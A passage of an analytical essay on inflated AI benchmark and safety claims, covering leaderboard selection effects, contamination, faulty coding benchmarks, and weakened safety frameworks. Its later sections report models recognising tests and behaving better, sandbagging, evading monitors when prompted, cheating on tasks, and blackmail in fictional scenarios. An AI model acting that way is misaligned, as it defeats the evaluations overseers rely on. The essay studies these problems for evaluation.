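where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve, and the best measured rating averages μ + mₙσ. For 27 variants mₙ is 2.00, so the winner's score is on average two standard deviations of noise above the truth. A rough check gives nearly the same answer. A single error is below 1.95 about 97.4% of the time, and 0.974²⁷ is about one half, so the largest of 27 errors exceeds 1.95 about half the time.

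The standard error of a model's score, σ, shrinks as more people vote. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a σ of about 11 if these are the usual 95% margins. In its reply to the study, Arena reported a gain of around 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes, which implies a σ of about 5.

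| Equally good variants tested | Average overstatement | In points, if σ = 5 | In points, if σ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 11 | 25 |

Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, which they report inconsistently as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that they chose the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily. The objection is sound, because those gains would need spreads of about 65 and 27 points respectively, far more than the noise in the team's real trial. A gain of 10 to 22 points from 27 equal variants is easier to defend, and it could still move a model up several places where ratings are close together.

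### Luck and real improvement

In practice, variants differ in quality, so a developer that tests 27 of them may find a better one. Arena's operators argue in *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, that helping developers find better variants is part of a benchmark's purpose.

If the variants differ in true rating, part of the winner's lead is real. When their true ratings have a standard deviation of τ, the winner's measured rating is on average mₙ√(τ² + σ²) above the mean of all the variants, and a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is real. Suppose τ and σ are both 10 points. The top scorer of 27 variants then scores about 28 points above the average variant but is only about 14 points better. Its score is 14 points too high, but customers still get a better model than if the developer had picked one at random.

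Leaderboard users get the model that was ranked only if the developer releases the variant it tested. Meta's Llama 4 entry on the Arena leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement that Willison (2025) quotes. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and added the public version of Llama 4 to the leaderboard separately.

Arena also denied that it had favoured large developers. It replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that anyone could enter as many variants as the site had room for. It has since tightened those rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the model's release. A developer that wants a score at launch for a model not yet fully released must confirm in writing that it will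 release the same model, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs. An earlier version of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), mentions a public log of changes to Arena's methods and a list of retired models. Arena now also shows the best and worst rank each model could have, given the margins of error.

Votes cast after the release help when luck has inflated a variant's score, because the luck won't carry over to new votes. But if Arena pools them with the earlier votes, they reduce the overstatement without removing it. With 3,000 votes from before the release and 2,000 from after, three fifths of the overstatement would remain.

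Developers can still test several variants on Arena, which shares the results only with them. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that Arena's first reply ignored the unpublished scores, which would help outsiders judge how well a developer was doing. Arena now sells evaluations, so it has more reason to avoid annoying developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

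### Learning the test

Contamination raises a score without any selection. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks, and its training data happens to contain the answers to a random fifth of them. If the model has memorised those answers, it gets that fifth right and 60% of the rest, and scores 68%.

A developer can also train a model for the style of a test without giving it the answers. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only how much of the training data came from Arena. They tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users. For ArenaHard, another AI model judged whether each answer was better than one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

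| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copy of the model trained on the most Arena data won more than twice as often on ArenaHard as the copy trained on none, but did no better on the general exam. Arena replied that the result is not evidence of gains on the real leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters. ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation among existing models could break down once developers train for one of the two tests, as Goodhart's monetary relationship did.

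Developers had Arena data to train on. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all of it. Some prompts also recur, and 7.3% of those Cohere received from Arena in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. The researchers think companies probably used such data to gain an advantage, but don't show that any company did.

### Same benchmark, different conditions

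In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released models and published tables comparing them with rival models. Marie (2026) compared these tables in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* and found large differences in the scores reported for the same models. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its older model Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models.

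Marie suspects differences in the benchmark version, the scoring, the time and computing budget, or the harness, which is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and controls when it may try again. A harness called SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without any change to the model.

Extra attempts can matter even more. If a model has probability p of solving each task, and the tester counts a task as solved when any of k independent attempts succeeds, the expected score is

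1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 30% chance of solving each task on a single attempt would score 76% if it had four independent attempts and only one had to succeed. The higher score is a fair measure for a programmer who can run four solutions and keep one that works. It would mislead an insurer that needs software to fill in each claim form correctly the first time.

Companies often copy rivals' scores from the rivals' own announcements or from public leaderboards. Marie sees nothing wrong with this if the test conditions match and the company names its source. But a company may test its new model with the newest harness and the most compute, then list the result beside an older score that a rival's model achieved with a weaker setup. The table then looks like a direct comparison of the models, although no one tested them under the same conditions.

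Developers also publish results from benchmarks that only they have seen. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points to OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI didn't describe the test's contents or give scores for other companies' models. Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination, but it also lets a developer run several internal tests and publish only the one with the largest improvement. The arithmetic is the same as for the 27 variants. If a new model is no better than the old one on any of 10 equally noisy tests, the largest measured improvement will still average 1.54 standard deviations.

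A chart can make a result look more impressive even when its numbers are correct. If a company drew those two Expert-SWE scores as bars, the new model's bar would be 7% taller than the old one's with the axis starting at zero, but more than twice as tall with the axis starting at 65%.

### Two coding benchmarks fail an audit

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix problems in real open-source software. The model receives a description of a problem and writes a fix, and the tester checks it with the project's own tests, which the model can't see. Some of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Developers soon quoted scores on it in nearly every major launch.

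On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test checked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct solution with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

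The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. If those tasks were impossible and the other 418 were sound, no model could score above 84% without information about the hidden tests. The best published score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had information about benchmark tasks beyond what the task descriptions gave. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that a later version of the software had introduced it.

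OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini gave details of the problem and the exact correction. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have given some away, but OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for this. The examples are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training, but they don't measure how many points each model gained as a result.

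Faulty tests and contamination make each other worse. A capable model that has never seen the `get_annotation` task will probably fail it, while a weaker model that has memorised the name may pass. The weaker model can therefore rank higher.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice too five months later. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks. Researchers working with AI agents then judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public set, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the share at about 30%. It didn't put the 445 unflagged tasks through the same review, so more tasks may be broken.

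Some of the faults raised scores, because tests that checked too little could let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers thought this was the main problem in 9.4% of the public tasks, and the researchers working with AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

The top score, 80.3%, suggests that models were passing many broken tasks. A model that solved all the sound tasks and only the sound ones would score 72.6% if 200 tasks were broken, or 65.9% if 249 were. At least 8 to 14 points of the top score must therefore have come from broken tasks, whether the model submitted incomplete fixes, guessed the hidden requirements or remembered them. OpenAI's screening found contamination in Pro as well, though less often, and no model reproduced a complete solution.

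OpenAI deserves some credit for discrediting a benchmark it had built and then admitting that the replacement was poor. But Ganhotra notes that it didn't say which tasks it had judged broken, so outsiders can't recalculate old scores. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish the results of its audits, the hidden requirements of its tests and a second score on the sound tasks. Developers already knew about some of the problems. OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation in Pro when it launched GPT-5.5, and Anthropic published a similar note with Claude Opus 4.7, but both companies still reported the scores.

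### Ten "unsolved" problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a website listing which are still open. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

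Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The site listed a problem as "open" if Bloom didn't know of a paper that solved it, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, reports that the original post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had repeated the claim apologised. The Decoder adds that one of them, Sébastien Bubeck, knew what GPT-5 had contributed but still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions".

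Weil may have believed the claim, but opening one of the papers would have shown that it was false, so it was inflation as defined here. The claim didn't last long because Bloom could check it against the same papers. Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked an Expert-SWE score this way.

AI has since gone far beyond what Weil claimed. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and in July Levent Alpöge presented Claude Fable 5's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. By August, Erdős's problems had become the source of AI's greatest successes in mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). On November 20 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*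 (djbinder, 2026) describes the best AI systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems.

These results are real, but a list of successes doesn't show how often the models fail. As the mathematician Terence Tao said in a 2026 lecture, "Successes are announced and failures are not." *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) does report the failures. An AI agent tried 353 open Erdős problems and solved 9, with a computer checking each proof, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. At $300 per problem, each solution would have cost about $12,000 including the failed attempts, which is still cheap for a new theorem.

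Bloom has since helped build a test that counts failures too. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models the same 68 open problems and $300 to spend on each. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. Bloom had chosen the problems for difficulty and mathematical interest, and all were still unsolved in August 2026, so even two solutions is a strong result. Models with larger budgets could presumably solve more.

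### Research that tests old models

Readers who distrust the companies may turn to academic research, but it often understates what AI can do. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models and measured how far the models in each paper trailed the best one available at the time. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by merging many benchmarks into one scale, with GPT-5, released in August 2025, set at 150. The median gap was 10.45 points and was growing by about 4 points a year.

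Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a gap of 10.45 points represents roughly nine months of progress. The gap may be an overestimate, because most papers don't give the date of their tests and the researchers often had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that did give a date and had a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months. Someone who reads a paper a year after its tests is a further year behind.

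About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not realise the researchers used a cheap model with its reasoning switched off. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that slow publication and limited access to models may be responsible, and they don't accuse anyone of bad faith. They also warn that a newer model might have failed the same tests.

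### Levels, rankings and trends

Inflation most easily distorts the level of a score. Opus 5 scored 26.9% or 50.3% on AutomationBench depending on who reported it, so customers can't tell from either figure how much of their own work the model could do.

Rankings are more reliable when the differences are large or every model faces the same conditions. Luck may explain a 10-point lead on Arena, but almost certainly not a 100-point lead. Anthropic and Meta both ranked Opus 5 above Sol, even though Meta's scores were about twice Anthropic's. Rankings of close rivals are unreliable, particularly if one developer has tested 27 variants and another has tested one.

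Measurements by outsiders are the best evidence for trends, and they indicate very fast progress. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on Epoch's index, 24 points above GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier. The evaluator METR measures the length of tasks that an AI model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches 27 hours.

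These measurements have weaknesses too. Epoch's index can inherit contamination from the benchmarks it combines, and agents can raise their results by cheating on tasks. But an error would have to be very large to explain METR's trend. Even if the latest figure were double the true value and the first were accurate, the length of task would still have grown from 1 hour to 13.5 hours in 20 months, doubling about every five months.

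A constant exaggeration would not distort the growth rate, which is the reasoning behind Nove's law of equal cheating for Soviet output. On a single benchmark, the exaggeration often grows because contamination builds up as copies of the tasks spread online. Part of the 57-point rise in SWE-Bench Pro scores may therefore not reflect greater capability. Faulty tests can also hide progress. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only 6 points in the six months before OpenAI retired it, and a government that relied on it might have concluded that AI coding had almost stopped improving.

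## How safety claims outrun their evidence

Thomas Bloom could refute OpenAI's claim about ten Erdős problems by pointing to papers that already contained the solutions. Safety claims are harder to refute because they are usually claims that something is absent. A developer can prove that its model can write a working exploit by having it write one, but a failed attempt proves much less, because a different prompt, better tools or another week of testing might have worked.

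Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability, but not that it has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective throughout the tests produces the same results as a model that has none. They accept that such tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as those about demographic bias.

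### What a clean result is worth

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. If it does, a thorough test will find the ability 90% of the time and a weak test 20% of the time. Neither test raises false alarms. After a clean result from a test that detects the ability with probability d, the chance that the model has it anyway is

0.3(1 − d) / (0.3(1 − d) + 0.7).

This comes to about 4% for the thorough test and 26% for the weak one. In both cases the developer can truthfully write that its tests found no evidence of the ability, but the weak test finds nothing 94% of the time, compared with 73% for the thorough test. A developer that wants good news therefore has a reason to choose the weak test, and it never needs to falsify a result. Its report is inflated if it could easily have run the thorough test.

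Testing can also be weak because testers lack time. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, a July 2026 Axios article, reports that some testers said they were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often shared a single connection to the model and quickly hit its usage limits. The article doesn't report how common this is, but a test run under these conditions has a lower d, and a reader who sees only the clean result can't tell.

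A low failure rate per attempt can also leave a high risk over many attempts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document for the model to read. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰). OpenAI uses a stricter measure for some of its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get help that a model should refuse. In those tests, an attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model fails if any of them works. This measure is closer to what a bank or hospital needs to know.

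### A verdict of "below the threshold"

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. One of its conclusions is that the model does not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if either of two conditions holds:

- it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost;
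- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is automating the research.

Anthropic used to rely partly on automated tests in which a model carries out research tasks. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of these tests, so the company no longer gives the tests much weight and did not run them on Mythos 5.1.

For the first condition, Anthropic relied mainly on its employees' experience using the model in their daily work. They found that the model wasn't close to replacing researchers, particularly senior ones. It often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to verify important claims. Anthropic describes these weaknesses in general terms without quoting any examples.

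For the second condition, Anthropic scored the model on its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The score was about 162, with a margin of error from 158 to 169, which was above the long-run trend but in line with the faster pace since Claude Mythos Preview in April. The company also checked internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research and found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Anthropic has removed many of these measures from the public version of its risk report because they are sensitive.

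Anthropic's conclusion that the model "does not cross" the threshold may well be right. A company that uses a model every day would probably notice if it could do its researchers' jobs, and tests by the outside evaluator METR were consistent with the conclusion. But outsiders can't examine the employees' experience or the redacted measures, and have to trust Anthropic to separate the effect of AI from that of new staff and computers. Anthropic also says it is less confident than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer distinguish between models and it sees early signs of possible acceleration. Someone who reads only the conclusion would miss these reservations.

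Judgement also decided whether the model crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic ran two automated tests relevant to that threshold, and the model passed at least one of the marks the company had set for notable ability on each. Anthropic still placed the model below the threshold because experts who worked with it found its ideas unoriginal and its plans too optimistic. Those experts generally used an earlier variant without the usual refusals, and Anthropic suspects that these weaknesses were somewhat worse in that variant. The company still considers the experts' results relevant, and it added safeguards as a precaution.

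A safety verdict can also depend on an earlier verdict about an older model. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties compared with Claude Fable 5, which it had rated as a "very low" alignment risk. In August the company raised its general assessment of this risk to "low", citing recent disclosures about models' behavior in hacking tests. The July comparison may have been accurate, but Anthropic had probably rated the older model's risk too low. The company gave no number for either rating, so nobody outside it can say how much the assessed risk rose.

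### Claims that outsiders can check

*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) examined whether a reader could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released with each claim. It scored the claims on a six-part reproducibility rubric and found that only 21%, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The main faults were ambiguous wording, incomplete test descriptions and lack of access to what a reader would need to repeat the test.

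A claim such as "our model rarely assists with cyberattacks" could be hard to check for three reasons. "Rarely" could mean one request in a hundred or one in a million. A reader also doesn't know how many attempts the testers made or what tools they used. Even with those details, the reader might not have access to the version of the model that the developer tested.

Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and another person might have scored some claims differently. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the margin of error would put the figure anywhere between about 13% and 33%. The sample also includes claims about performance, so the 21% does not describe safety claims alone. A claim that nobody can verify may still be true.

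A larger audit, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, suggests that safety claims are less well supported than average. It rated 412 claims from 24 reports by the testing project HELM and 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About 38% of all the claims were well supported, but only 26% of the safety claims were. Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, so these figures may not apply to the largest companies.

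### Convenient readings of a threshold

A developer whose model reaches a threshold can argue that the threshold doesn't apply. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. xAI justified the release by saying the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control may be a greater risk with coding agents, because they take actions as well as produce text. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. The account of incentives given earlier predicts scores just inside a limit, but a single score could also be a coincidence or reflect real improvement.

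Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies and has accused OpenAI and Google of breaking theirs. The case against OpenAI began in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company classified as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project interprets OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring models with that classification to have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its operators' intentions. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

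OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had intended to require these safeguards only if a model was also capable of long-range autonomy, or working on its own for long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear. Under OpenAI's reading, the requirement may never apply, because the company says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. No independent body could settle the dispute before the model's release.

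In the same month, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A Google spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had also run further safety tests and that these supported the launch.

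Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which is plausible but unproven. The case against Google doesn't depend on this inference, because a rise of 53 points looks like a material increase whichever model produced it. But in the passage Gallagher quotes, Google promises to run evaluations, not to publish them. If Google tested the update before launch, it may have kept this promise without giving outsiders a way to confirm it.

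### Rewriting the framework

A company can also make its claim of compliance true by changing its safety framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A model that crossed certain thresholds would have forced Anthropic into a very costly slowdown while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

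Karnofsky's argument fits the earlier model of lump-sum rewards. Removing the commitment to pause reduces the incentive to understate a dangerous ability and may make Anthropic's reports more accurate, but the company also no longer has to stop when it accurately reports a danger. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate the cost.

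Gallagher also complains that, shortly before California's transparency law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. The detailed promises in the scaling policy are therefore voluntary, and an auditor who checked Anthropic against the legally binding document would probably find that the company complied.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often companies tell readers about such changes. The study compared successive versions of the frameworks, commitment by commitment, and checked whether the company's own account of the revision showed that each commitment had changed and in which direction. Across eight revisions that came with an account, 64% of the material changes were not fully identified. Companies left out roughly half of these and named only the general topic of the rest.

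| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Changes not fully identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |

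Of the changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced, 75% weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Companies were also less open about these changes, failing to fully identify 70% of them, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its commitments in version 3.0, but didn't mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, the largest.

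Google DeepMind's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened", but its threshold for AI research became less specific. The threshold had applied to a model capable of "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", and the newer version says "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A model that doubled the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress would have met the old example. The company could now include more recent, faster years in its baseline, which would make the same acceleration look smaller, and the threshold no longer includes a number to indicate how much acceleration is substantial.

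Zhu's percentages are less certain than the examples. Claude models did much of the coding, using codes and rules that Zhu wrote, and no second person coded the changes independently. The coders disagreed most about whether a company had identified a change fully or only in part. In a sample of 50 commitments, however, two other Claude models produced rates only a few points lower than Zhu's. Nobody has made a similar count for other industries, so 64% may be normal for documents of this kind. Zhu also makes no claim about motives, since the people who write such announcements may care more about what is new.

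### Safety scores that measure something else

A developer can also point to a rising score on a safety benchmark. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether such scores measured safety or just general ability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. From these they calculated a general capability score, the weighted average that best captured the differences between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by general capability.

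Scores on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions in conversation, had a 78.7% correlation with general ability. For Chatbot Arena, the correlation was 62.1%. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so these two "alignment" tests tracked general ability about as closely as a typical capability benchmark does. A developer could train a larger model, watch its scores rise and announce progress on alignment, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

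Even when the correlation is high, the improvement may have value, since a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. But the developer may have done nothing for safety beyond what it would have done to sell a better product. MT-Bench and Arena are also easy targets, because both measure mainly which answers people prefer.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether they are unsafe. Under one scoring rule, R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge exam. When the researchers counted only how often a model recognised harmless records as harmless, the correlation fell to 0.16. A developer could therefore make the same test look more or less independent of general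 ability by choosing how to score it.

R-Judge's main score, F1, combines precision, the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall, the share of unsafe records it catches. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. A program that always answers "unsafe" without reading the records catches every unsafe one, so its recall is 1. Its precision is 0.527, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models' scores.

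The benchmarks also disagree about which models are safest. The table ranks three of the 18 models that completed all three main tests.

| Model | Recognises harmless records (R-Judge) | Resists planted instructions (InjecAgent) | Does not complete harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18th | 17th | 1st |
| o3-mini | 1st | joint 6th | 4th |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 6th | 1st | 13th |

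Meta could truthfully advertise Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly weak model, as the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm. That score depends on how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model that tries and fails scores the same as one that refuses. The three benchmarks can disagree and still be valid because they test different things, but their disagreement lets a developer choose which ranking to quote.

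More capable models can even behave worse. Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets (a correlation of −0.44). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary evidence of a similar pattern in several other benchmarks. So safetywashing is a risk with some benchmarks, but a developer can't count on a larger model to improve every safety score.

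### Models that recognise a test

Safety results can overstate how well a model will behave in use, even if every employee is honest and the test is well designed. This happens if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behaves better as a result.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 40% of tests, the developer measures a misbehaviour rate of 6%. Its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90% of tests, so the developer measures 1% and reports that misbehaviour has fallen by five sixths, even though the rate in real use has not changed.

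Developers' documents suggest that models are getting better at recognising tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The company had so far found only modest effects on behaviour. Park reports in *OpenAI's Astra System Card Confirms First Model to Reach Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* that Apollo Research put the rate of evaluation awareness for GPT-6 Astra at 41.1%. Such rates depend heavily on how artificial the scenarios look, so rates from different testers aren't comparable.

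Counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning can also miss cases where the model recognises the test without writing this down. OpenAI revised the Astra card on September 9 to stress this limitation. The card distinguishes metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, from oversight gaming, in which it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test.

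A related problem is that a model may deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI prompted Astra to evade its monitors, the model was able to sandbag without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted. But a low score is the usual evidence that a model is below a threshold, and a developer that can't detect sandbagging has less reason to trust that score. Anthropic says its monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, but how well that monitoring detects sandbagging is unknown.

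Researchers may detect deception better by examining a model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple classifiers trained on this activity caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, such a classifier would raise about ten false alarms for each deception it caught. It also needs access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely have.

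A developer is dishonest only if it knows that its new model recognises far more tests as tests than the old one did, and presents a lower rate of misbehaviour as an improvement without disclosing that difference.

### Do developers exaggerate danger?

Some critics make the opposite accusation, that AI companies exaggerate how dangerous their models are because a dangerous model seems powerful. OpenAI faced this accusation early, after it announced the text generator GPT-2 in February 2019. It at first released only a small version, saying that people might misuse the full model, for example to produce fake news and spam. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

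GPT-2 was weak by current standards, and the fears about it now look excessive. They may still have been sincere, since OpenAI had described the staged release as an experiment and could not know how people would use the model. Warnings of danger are hard to refute because, if nothing bad happens, the company can say that its caution worked.

Claude Mythos Preview is a better test because outsiders could compare Anthropic's warning about it with later evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic described "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks". It cited the model's hacking ability as a reason to restrict access to selected organisations, which would use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend,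 but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. The warning therefore had a sound basis, but readers who took it to mean an equal leap in every part of hacking would have overestimated the model.

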